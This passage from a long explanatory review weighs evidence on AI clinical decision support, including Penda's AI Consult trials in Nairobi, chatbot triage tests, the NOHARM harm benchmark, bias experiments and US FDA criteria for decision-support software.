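When two raters read the notes from the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement of this kind usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for the others. If an officer listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down, the visit would look worse than it was. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from fuller notes rather than better care.

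Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

The results also depended on coaching. In the first month, officers who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as officers whose alerts were recorded but hidden. The reduction in diagnostic errors was 6%, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with about 40% among officers who couldn't see the alerts. The reductions in the table come from this second period, so they measure the combined effect of the software and coaching.

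Officers with AI Consult also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits where the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed at 45 to 50%. This is some evidence against the worry that clinicians lose skills when they use AI, though the officers may partly have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Visits that needed few checks took about as long in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of checks rose, so officers probably spent the extra time dealing with alerts. An extra 3.4 minutes would take up about a third of a 10-minute appointment.

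Penda phoned patients eight days later, but only 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour is an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. Among patients who the raters thought had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A tool that stops unnecessary antibiotics could therefore make some patients less satisfied.

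Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports involved deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer who didn't have AI Consult, while the software recorded several red alerts without showing them. An infant with low oxygen saw an officer who did have it, but this was in the first weeks, when red alerts weren't reliably visible. The reviewers thought correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths.

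### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a mostly different group of researchers began a trial of almost the same tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

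The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Staff who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included:

- returning with symptoms that had not cleared up
- needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care
- suffering a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

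Kenyan family physicians reviewed each possible failure, also without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure were 1.08 times as high with AI as without it. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, this odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, so the trial did not establish any difference.

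Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the direction changed, but the most likely reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, regardless of what the officer does, the raw comparison makes AI look worse than it is. This invented example shows how that can happen.

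| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

Treatment failed less often with AI than without it in each clinic, but more often overall, because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. Differences between officers could have the same effect. A few busy officers with many failures count heavily in the raw total, and the adjustment reduces their influence.

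The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public misleadingly describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. The AI group had more failures, and the 23% is an adjusted difference in odds that may be due to chance.

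### How a trial this large can miss a benefit

The trial's ability to detect an effect depends mostly on the number of failures, and there were only 196 among nearly 10,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but few changes in medicine work that well across every kind of complaint.

The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, is

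7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. As in the trial, the table's numbers include an extra 50% because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and they allow for researchers losing contact with 10% of patients.

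| Fall in treatment failures | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | about 7,700 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | about 36,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | about 244,000 |

The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, close to the middle row. If that is the true effect, the trial was only about a quarter of the size needed. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so they make both a large harm and a very large benefit unlikely.

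The trial was also too small to show whether AI Consult affects the most serious outcomes. Fourteen patients seen with AI and 17 seen without it died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

Most illnesses in primary care also get better by themselves. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. A child with a cold will usually recover even if the officer prescribes the wrong medicine. For slower diseases, the two-week follow-up can be too short to show the harm from a missed diagnosis. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might well have seemed fine on day 14 and been counted as a success.

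The comparison may also understate the effect AI Consult would have at other clinics. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, which leaves less room for improvement. The earlier version of the tool had been available at all 16 clinics in 2024, so some officers in the group without AI may have kept habits they learned from it.

### Better notes, but not clearly better care

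A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's notes. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. These results are statistically strong and agree with the 2025 study, but they share its weakness. The officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing.

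The trial's results for specific conditions are less encouraging:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Of these, started treatment | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| Adults classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 50% | 54% |
| Of these, tested for diabetes | 5.1% | 5.8% |

Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant, and the result was worse with AI. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the LLM had recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes. Either way, officers tested only about one in 18 of the people they considered at risk, and AI Consult didn't change that. High blood pressure and diabetes often cause no symptoms, so an officer treating a cough can easily put off checking for them, and an on-screen reminder does not seem to have prevented this.

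Officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often with AI as without it. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI, more than the 4 cents that the LLM cost to run.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better notes mean better care at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Other physicians later judged some of the plans from the notes alone.

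The physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans written with AI, but those who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The advice led health workers to change their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. They also ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative and more tests for urinary infections and anaemia, but the tests didn't detect significantly more of these conditions.

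The Nigerian findings are a good reason to be cautious about the gains at Penda. The health workers, patients and software in Nigeria were different from those in Nairobi, so the same thing may not have happened at Penda. But neither Penda study had a second clinician examine the patients, so neither can rule it out.

### How officers responded to the alerts

The trial's family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%. They considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2% and were neutral about the rest.

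Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the responses (71.6%) unjustified. Officers had ignored the advice in at most 232 of these, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484. Many may have done only part of what the alert called for, such as changing a drug but leaving out a test.

Some may have had good reasons that the record didn't show. In the 2025 study, one officer complained that AI Consult flagged injections even when the note recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. A patient may also be unable to afford a test, or may already have left.

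Officers in the trial missed good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, whereas over-reliance was a serious problem in some of the trials with written cases. The trial may have produced less benefit than the 2025 study partly because it added no incentives to use the tool. This could also explain why the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Visits were very slightly longer with AI, but the increase was far smaller than the 3.4 minutes in the earlier study. If officers improve care mainly by spending time on the alerts, a tool that doesn't lengthen visits may not improve care much.

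Results seemed worse in an earlier review of the push-button version. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the final note. When the officer's first note contained a risk, the LLM's advice led to a full or partial correction in only 22% of cases.

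When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that in most of them the LLM had failed to point out a mistake the officer had already made. An officer can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice means changing the plan. The two percentages therefore show that the tool failed to correct many mistakes, not that officers found harmful advice more convincing than good advice.

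### Virtual urgent care in Los Angeles

The best-known American comparison of AI and doctors with real patients is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). It covers 461 video visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect but does not measure what happened to the patients. Cedars-Sinai Connect is an urgent care service in which patients first answer about 25 questions in a five-minute chat. The AI, made by K Health, uses the answers and the patient's record to suggest diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and referrals. It is a set of statistical models, not an LLM, trained on the records of an online clinic, with added rules from medical guidelines.

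| Rating of the recommendations | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms, where doctors often prescribed without ordering the recommended tests, but it was small for coughs, colds and other respiratory symptoms. The doctors were better at handling patients' accounts that changed between the chat and the video call, and at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department. In one case similar to the breathless man's, the AI missed a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was breathless when lying down.

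K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped to extract the data and judge the cases. The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The study covered only the types of symptoms on which the AI had previously done well, and it left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, because the AI's confidence was too low for full recommendations. Those visits may well have been among the hardest, and the doctors had no comparable way to leave out difficult patients.

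Doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how often they did, so the study also does not show what happens when doctors use the AI. The ten-point gap suggests that the AI could catch some lapses in routine care if doctors looked at its recommendations.

### Other trials with patient outcomes

Older kinds of AI have no better record of improving patients' health. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies, published by the end of 2025, of AI that clinicians used in routine care. None of the systems was an LLM. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In one of them, which tested advice for physiotherapists, patients who received usual care did better on a measure of how well they could function.

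Some of these tools did find more disease. Software that read heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% of patients to 2.1%, or one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Such software could help a breathless patient, and it takes almost none of the GP's time. But software that searched records for signs of dementia increased diagnoses only when combined with a patient questionnaire.

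### Whether the results apply to older patients

Very few patients in the Kenyan studies were like the breathless man, who is 70. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the trial's main analysis (1.5%) were over 55. At the trial's overall rate, about three of them would have had a treatment failure, far too few to compare the groups. About 38% of the patients were under 18, 60% had a fever or infection, and only 5% had a heart or circulation problem. The 2024 review included 14 people aged 60 or over.

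*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that researchers have tested medical AI on patients they selected, not on frightened people who walk in and can only partly explain what is wrong. This criticism is fair for most written cases, but less so for Penda's trial, which accepted nearly everyone with a new complaint who didn't need emergency treatment. The trial's limits come mainly from who attends a clinic in Nairobi.

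Older patients could benefit more from a tool like AI Consult because they have more conditions for a clinician to overlook. Their treatment also fails more often, so a trial would need fewer of them to detect the same relative improvement. The 2024 review offers some support for a larger benefit. Reviewers found a severe or life-threatening risk in 15% of officers' first notes on patients aged 40 to 59, compared with 9% overall.

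The LLM also gave potentially harmful advice in 15 of the 150 visits in this age group. In 13 of the 15, the advice appeared in the final note, a higher share than the 58% for all ages. These numbers are small, and many of the patients were in their forties. But when a patient has several diseases, advice about one is more likely to conflict with another, and the officer has more to check before accepting it.

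AI Consult also works from what the clinician enters during the visit. This may be enough for a feverish child who recently became ill. For the breathless man, the tool would have information about his wrist operations only if the GP typed it in, and a GP who thought to do that might already suspect a connection. A version for older patients would also have to read letters and old notes, which would bring in errors and omissions. It would probably raise more alerts per visit too, and the 2025 study suggests that each alert takes time.

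Clinicians' training and experience also matter. Clinical officers train for three years before a supervised internship, and an experienced GP may make fewer of the mistakes that AI Consult catches. Richard Riley, a statistician on the trial, says that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. LLMs newer than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but that alone would not make clinicians act on it.

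A trial for patients like the breathless man would also need a different outcome measure. Doctors typically take years to diagnose amyloidosis of the heart, so a 14-day follow-up would miss nearly all the benefit of suspecting it earlier. Researchers could instead measure how long patients wait for the right diagnosis and how many go into hospital in the meantime.

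## False alarms, missed emergencies and facts the text leaves out

An AI system that suggests more diseases will catch more of those a GP would miss, but it will also raise more false alarms. A trial that measured how long patients like the breathless man wait for a diagnosis would therefore also have to count the patients who were tested for diseases they didn't have.

### Why a longer list can do harm

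Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 of a GP's patients, and an AI tool flags it in 90% of the patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, the tool will probably flag the one who has the disease and about 50 who don't, so about 1 in 51 of its flags will be correct.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The tool is 18 times as likely to name the disease for a patient who has it as for one who doesn't (90% ÷ 5%). Its suggestion raises the odds that the patient has the disease from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of 1.8%.

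The same tool would look excellent on a set of test cases in which half the patients had the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | A GP's patients | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1 | 500 |
| Correct suggestions | 0.9 | 450 |
| False alarms | 50 | 25 |
| Share of suggestions that are right | 1.8% | 94.7% |

Many test sets contain far more serious illness than a GP sees. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six LLMs chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes described patients who needed an emergency department immediately. A program that sent every patient straight to an emergency department would have scored 50%. Microsoft's NEJM cases included no healthy patients.

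False alarms add up when a tool looks for many diseases. If the tool checked for 20 diseases like this one, it would raise an average of one false alarm per visit. Spending two minutes on each would take up an average of a fifth of a GP's 10-minute consultation. For half of its suggestions to be right, the tool could wrongly suggest each disease for only about 1 in 1,100 patients without it, instead of 1 in 20.

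### What follows a false alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the GP does next. Suppose 80% of patients with the disease would answer yes to a certain question, but only 10% of the others would. If the GP asks it before ordering anything, only about six of the 51 suggestions will lead to a test. Asking takes a few seconds per suggestion, but the GP would dismiss about one in five patients who have the disease.

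A GP who orders a test for all 51 patients may also get incidental findings, which are results that call for action but are unrelated to the reason for the test. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that up to 52% of scans and laboratory tests produce one. At that rate, testing the 50 patients without the disease would produce 26. This is an upper estimate, and a blood test for one substance would produce far fewer than a chest scan.

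An incidental finding can start a cascade of phone calls, visits, tests and treatment. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed 376 US internists, nearly all of whom had seen this happen. At least once a month, about 31% saw a cascade that led to nothing important, and 15% saw one that led to something worth treating. Most had seen a cascade lead to an invasive test (77%), an emergency department visit (55%) or a hospital stay (51%).

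| Harm from cascades | Doctors reporting it |
|---|---|
| Psychological harm to patients | 68.4% |
| Burden of treatment on patients | 65.4% |
| Financial burden on patients | 57.5% |
| Physical harm to patients | 15.6% |
| The doctor's own wasted time and effort | 69.1% |

About a fifth of the doctors phoned patients at least once a week because of cascades. A false alarm in one short appointment can therefore take time from later ones.

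These figures come from doctors' memories, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They show how many doctors had ever seen each kind of harm, not how often a cascade causes it. Cascades can also be worthwhile, since 59% of the doctors had seen one uncover a cancer. The survey predates LLMs and covered cascades that began with tests doctors had already ordered, so it can't show how many extra cascades an LLM would start. But a third of the doctors said the test behind their most recent cascade may not have been appropriate, and a tool that makes rare diseases seem more likely could lead to more such tests.

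LLMs might also help to stop cascades. Two thirds of the doctors wanted laboratory and scan reports to include evidence-based advice on what to do next. Software could supply this advice, provided it would recommend no further action when appropriate.

### Emergencies that chatbots miss

The opposite error is to reassure someone who is seriously ill. Much of the recent evidence concerns chatbots that patients use without a clinician to catch mistakes. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Among people who used AI for this purpose, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

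Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advising too little urgency, and over-triage is advising too much. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot soon after its launch in January 2026. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs or laboratory results. For each of these 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. They tested each vignette 16 times with different personal details.

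ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%), an error that could be fatal. In 83 of 128 responses about complaints that people could have monitored at home (65%), it recommended more urgent care than they needed, usually an ordinary appointment. This would fill short appointments with people who don't need them.

The 52% figure is based on only two illnesses, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health often identified the warning signs in the asthma case but discounted them, for instance because the man could still speak in full sentences. In a further test of stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, it recommended the emergency department all 128 times.

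Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They first used the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer. They then rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. Two LLMs converted these answers to the four levels, and the last column uses the stricter LLM's scores.

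| Responses recommending the emergency department now | ChatGPT Health | Newer models, original prompt | Newer models, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

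The newer models' under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt and 50% with free answers. When the researchers kept the patient's wording but again asked for a letter answer, the rate was 21%. All the free answers that scored too low still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, and many included advice to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the wheezing returned. A patient could follow that advice safely only by taking the reading and acting on it.

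Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay, but a physician who checked responses for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the man necessarily needed an emergency department. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general.

The newer models' improvement is also smaller than it looks in the table. They saw only the plain version of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health had got three of those four plain versions right. Across the plain versions of all 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level 80.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the newer models using the original prompt.

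Tests with more emergencies have found lower rates of under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers breathing problems such as the breathless man's. In its 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 5.5% of responses. Across all 112 vignettes, 97% of the chatbots' errors were overestimates of urgency.

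Newer versions were not consistently better in the psychiatric test. The newer Gemini Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate overall than the older one, but the share of emergencies it recognised was 3.6 points lower. The newer Claude Sonnet was 5.4 points less accurate overall, but the share of emergencies it recognised was 7.1 points higher. Each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, so these changes in recognition amount to one or two cases.

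As with AMIE, the chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify the errors. They stated high confidence in 96% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

*SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of health chatbots for South Africa, Kenya and India in which simulated patients kept talking after the first answer. Some chatbots correctly identified an emergency but later withdrew the emergency advice. A test with only one question and answer can't detect this, and a user who didn't want to go to hospital might even rate the conversation highly. The developers fixed the failures they found before releasing or expanding the services.

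### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

Clinicians usually ask an LLM a different question, about what to do for a patient they have already seen. *First, do NOHARM*, by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), tests this with 100 cases based on written questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

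In the 2026 version of the study, recommendations from 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

In one case that drew harmful advice, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction.

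The large share of omissions in NOHARM is consistent with the argument against longer lists of diagnoses, because many of the omissions were of patient advice or follow-up rather than rare diseases. A GP can benefit from a more complete plan for a known problem without wanting 20 more diagnoses to consider.

NOHARM also gives limited weight to the harm from false alarms. The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on the health system. Every patient had a problem that a doctor thought warranted a specialist's advice, and Wu and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to straightforward primary care visits. A system that did well on NOHARM could still order too many tests if it were used for every patient in a practice.

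The omission rate may also be somewhat too high, because the LLM that graded the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it but didn't state it. A doctor who reads "start the antibiotic" may not need a reminder to explain how to take it. Still, a GP with little time may follow the written plan and forget the steps it only implies.

The four specialised tools made fewer errors than the general models, but Oermann's group at NYU found the reverse. The studies' questions differed, and general models improved in NOHARM when prompted for complete advice. The specialised tools got worse with the same prompt, perhaps because developers had already tuned the tools' instructions.

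Wu and colleagues also gave cases to 101 US physicians, who wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone. But they often left out good advice from GPT-5.4. The physicians had also noticed things that GPT-5.4 missed, so adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have made the plans safer, and the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's.

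### What the examination adds

A GP may notice that a breathless man is grey and sweating before he says anything, and can listen to his lungs and press on his ankles to check for fluid. An LLM has none of this information unless someone types it in, which partly explains why AMIE's plans in Boston were less cost-effective than the clinicians'.

The ChatGPT Health vignettes came in versions with and without findings such as vital signs, examination results and laboratory tests, so they can be used to measure how much accuracy falls when those findings are missing. Among cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right 54.6% of the time without the findings and 77.9% with them. The newer models chose an acceptable level 76.9% of the time without them and 86.7% with them. The gap was smaller for the newer models, but their figures include cases with two acceptable answers, so the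 results don't show how much better these models handle missing findings.

The findings helped ChatGPT Health mostly by reducing false alarms. For complaints that people could have monitored at home, it recommended more urgent care than necessary in 95% of responses without the findings and 34% with them. In one case, a 24-year-old man had a sore throat and a slight fever. ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home all 16 times when it was given his normal white blood cell count and negative test for strep, a bacterial throat infection. Without those results, it recommended seeing a doctor 13 times.

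That advice was reasonable, because the man couldn't know whether he had strep. The scoring counted it as an error because both versions of the case had the same correct answer. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from a system recommending an examination whose results it didn't have. This still matters for short appointments, because each such recommendation can lead to another visit.

More findings can also make an answer worse. ChatGPT Health recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency in all 16 responses when it had only the symptoms, but in just 11 when it also had blood results, some of which were normal. In another case, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, although normal blood tests give no information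 about the risk of suicide.

An LLM can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. In about 9% of their free answers, the newer models asked the patient to take a measurement before deciding what to do. An LLM interviewing the breathless man before his appointment could ask him to press a thumb into his ankle and report whether it leaves a dent. But it could not listen to his heart, and he might press in the wrong place.

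None of these experiments measured the value of knowing a patient for years. A family doctor may know that the breathless man never complains and has always walked to the surgery, so his arrival by taxi is a warning sign. The record won't contain this unless the doctor wrote it down. Researchers could estimate how much this knowledge improves diagnosis by comparing patients' regular doctors with equally experienced doctors who have only the record.

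### When only the description of the patient changes

Researchers can test an AI system for bias by changing one personal detail and leaving the illness the same. In the ChatGPT Health study, 17.0% of responses about Black patients with urgent or emergency conditions understated the urgency, compared with 14.3% for white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer errors for Black patients to 14 points more. The comparison between women and men was just as uncertain. Problems with insurance, transport or time off work also had no significant effect. These were the closest the study came to testing income.

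A much larger experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas found bias in less obvious places (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). The researchers paired patients from real emergency records at two US hospitals. Both patients in a pair looked equally ill on arrival, but only one later got worse. LLMs chose which patient should go first. The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse and checked whether the choice changed.

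In 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail, adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change. But describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department shifted the choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The size of the effect varied by model.

Because a history of frequent visits might seem to be legitimate medical information, the researchers also compared neutral and stigmatising descriptions of the same history. The stigmatising wording did more damage in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and the patient's illness can't explain this difference.

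These results matter for any tool that reads the whole record. Older patients with several diseases see doctors often, and one irritated note about the breathless man's visits could lower the urgency an LLM assigns to his symptoms. A GP who knows him might ignore the remark. Software could remove such wording before the LLM processes the notes, but it would have to keep the record of his three visits with the same symptom.

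The findings on race and sex are less consistent across studies than the UT Southwestern results suggest. Alexander cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave racially and gender-biased answers about diagnosis and care. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on emergency triage for bias across combinations of race and sex, and describe the bias as pervasive in their title, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. Newer models may have improved on GPT-4, but these studies can't establish that because they used different patients and tasks. A hospital would have to test the model it planned to use.

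### Misleading details

Patients and relatives also give wrong or misleading details. The breathless man's wife might say that he is just out of shape. Ramaswamy and colleagues added similar remarks, in which family or friends played down the symptoms, to half of the ChatGPT Health prompts. When two levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Nearly all of the shifted recommendations were still acceptable, and the remarks did not significantly increase under-triage in clear-cut urgent cases.

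Newer models differ widely on the same prompts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the two emergencies that were described only by their symptoms.

| Responses recommending the emergency department now | Asthma | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

Claude Opus's answers varied more when the prompt included a reassuring remark. GPT-5.2's answers were unaffected, so this kind of remark does not change every model's answers, at least in these two cases.

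A relative's opinion is different from a false fact, such as the invented treatments several models accepted in the Mount Sinai test of discharge notes. Some planted details are true but irrelevant. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which distracting clinical details and disruptive patient behaviour lowered LLMs' diagnostic accuracy by an average of 21%. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a result in which 94% of previously correct answers failed when researchers varied the test. That figure measures how easily a determined tester can make a model fail, so it doesn't show how often ordinary patients would.

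NOHARM is closer to ordinary practice. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model scored worse on the changed cases, though scores fell less for the specialised clinical tools than for the general models. A long medical record contains many such details, so giving an LLM the breathless man's whole record could include the wrist operations that point to amyloidosis, but also dozens of facts that distract from them.

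## Regulation and liability when there is little time to check

An LLM that has read the breathless man's whole record may give his GP a good suggestion or one distorted by an irrelevant detail. US law exempts some diagnostic software from regulation on the assumption that a clinician can tell the difference by checking the reasons for the advice. But at the pace the CORA researchers expected of doctors, checking five suggested diagnoses would take six to nine minutes of a 10-minute appointment.

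### The US test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software that helps diagnose disease can count as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers which products the FDA intends to regulate.

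Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four criteria in the table. The examples are based on the guidance text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors | Using a cardiologist's written report on a heart tracing | Analysing the heart tracing itself |
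| It displays or analyses medical information | Using symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or guidelines | Using data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Giving a doctor a ranked list of options | Giving advice to patients, or sounding an alarm for sepsis |
| The professional can review the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software | Showing the guideline, the patient's details and any missing information | Advising on an urgent decision, or hiding what influenced the advice |

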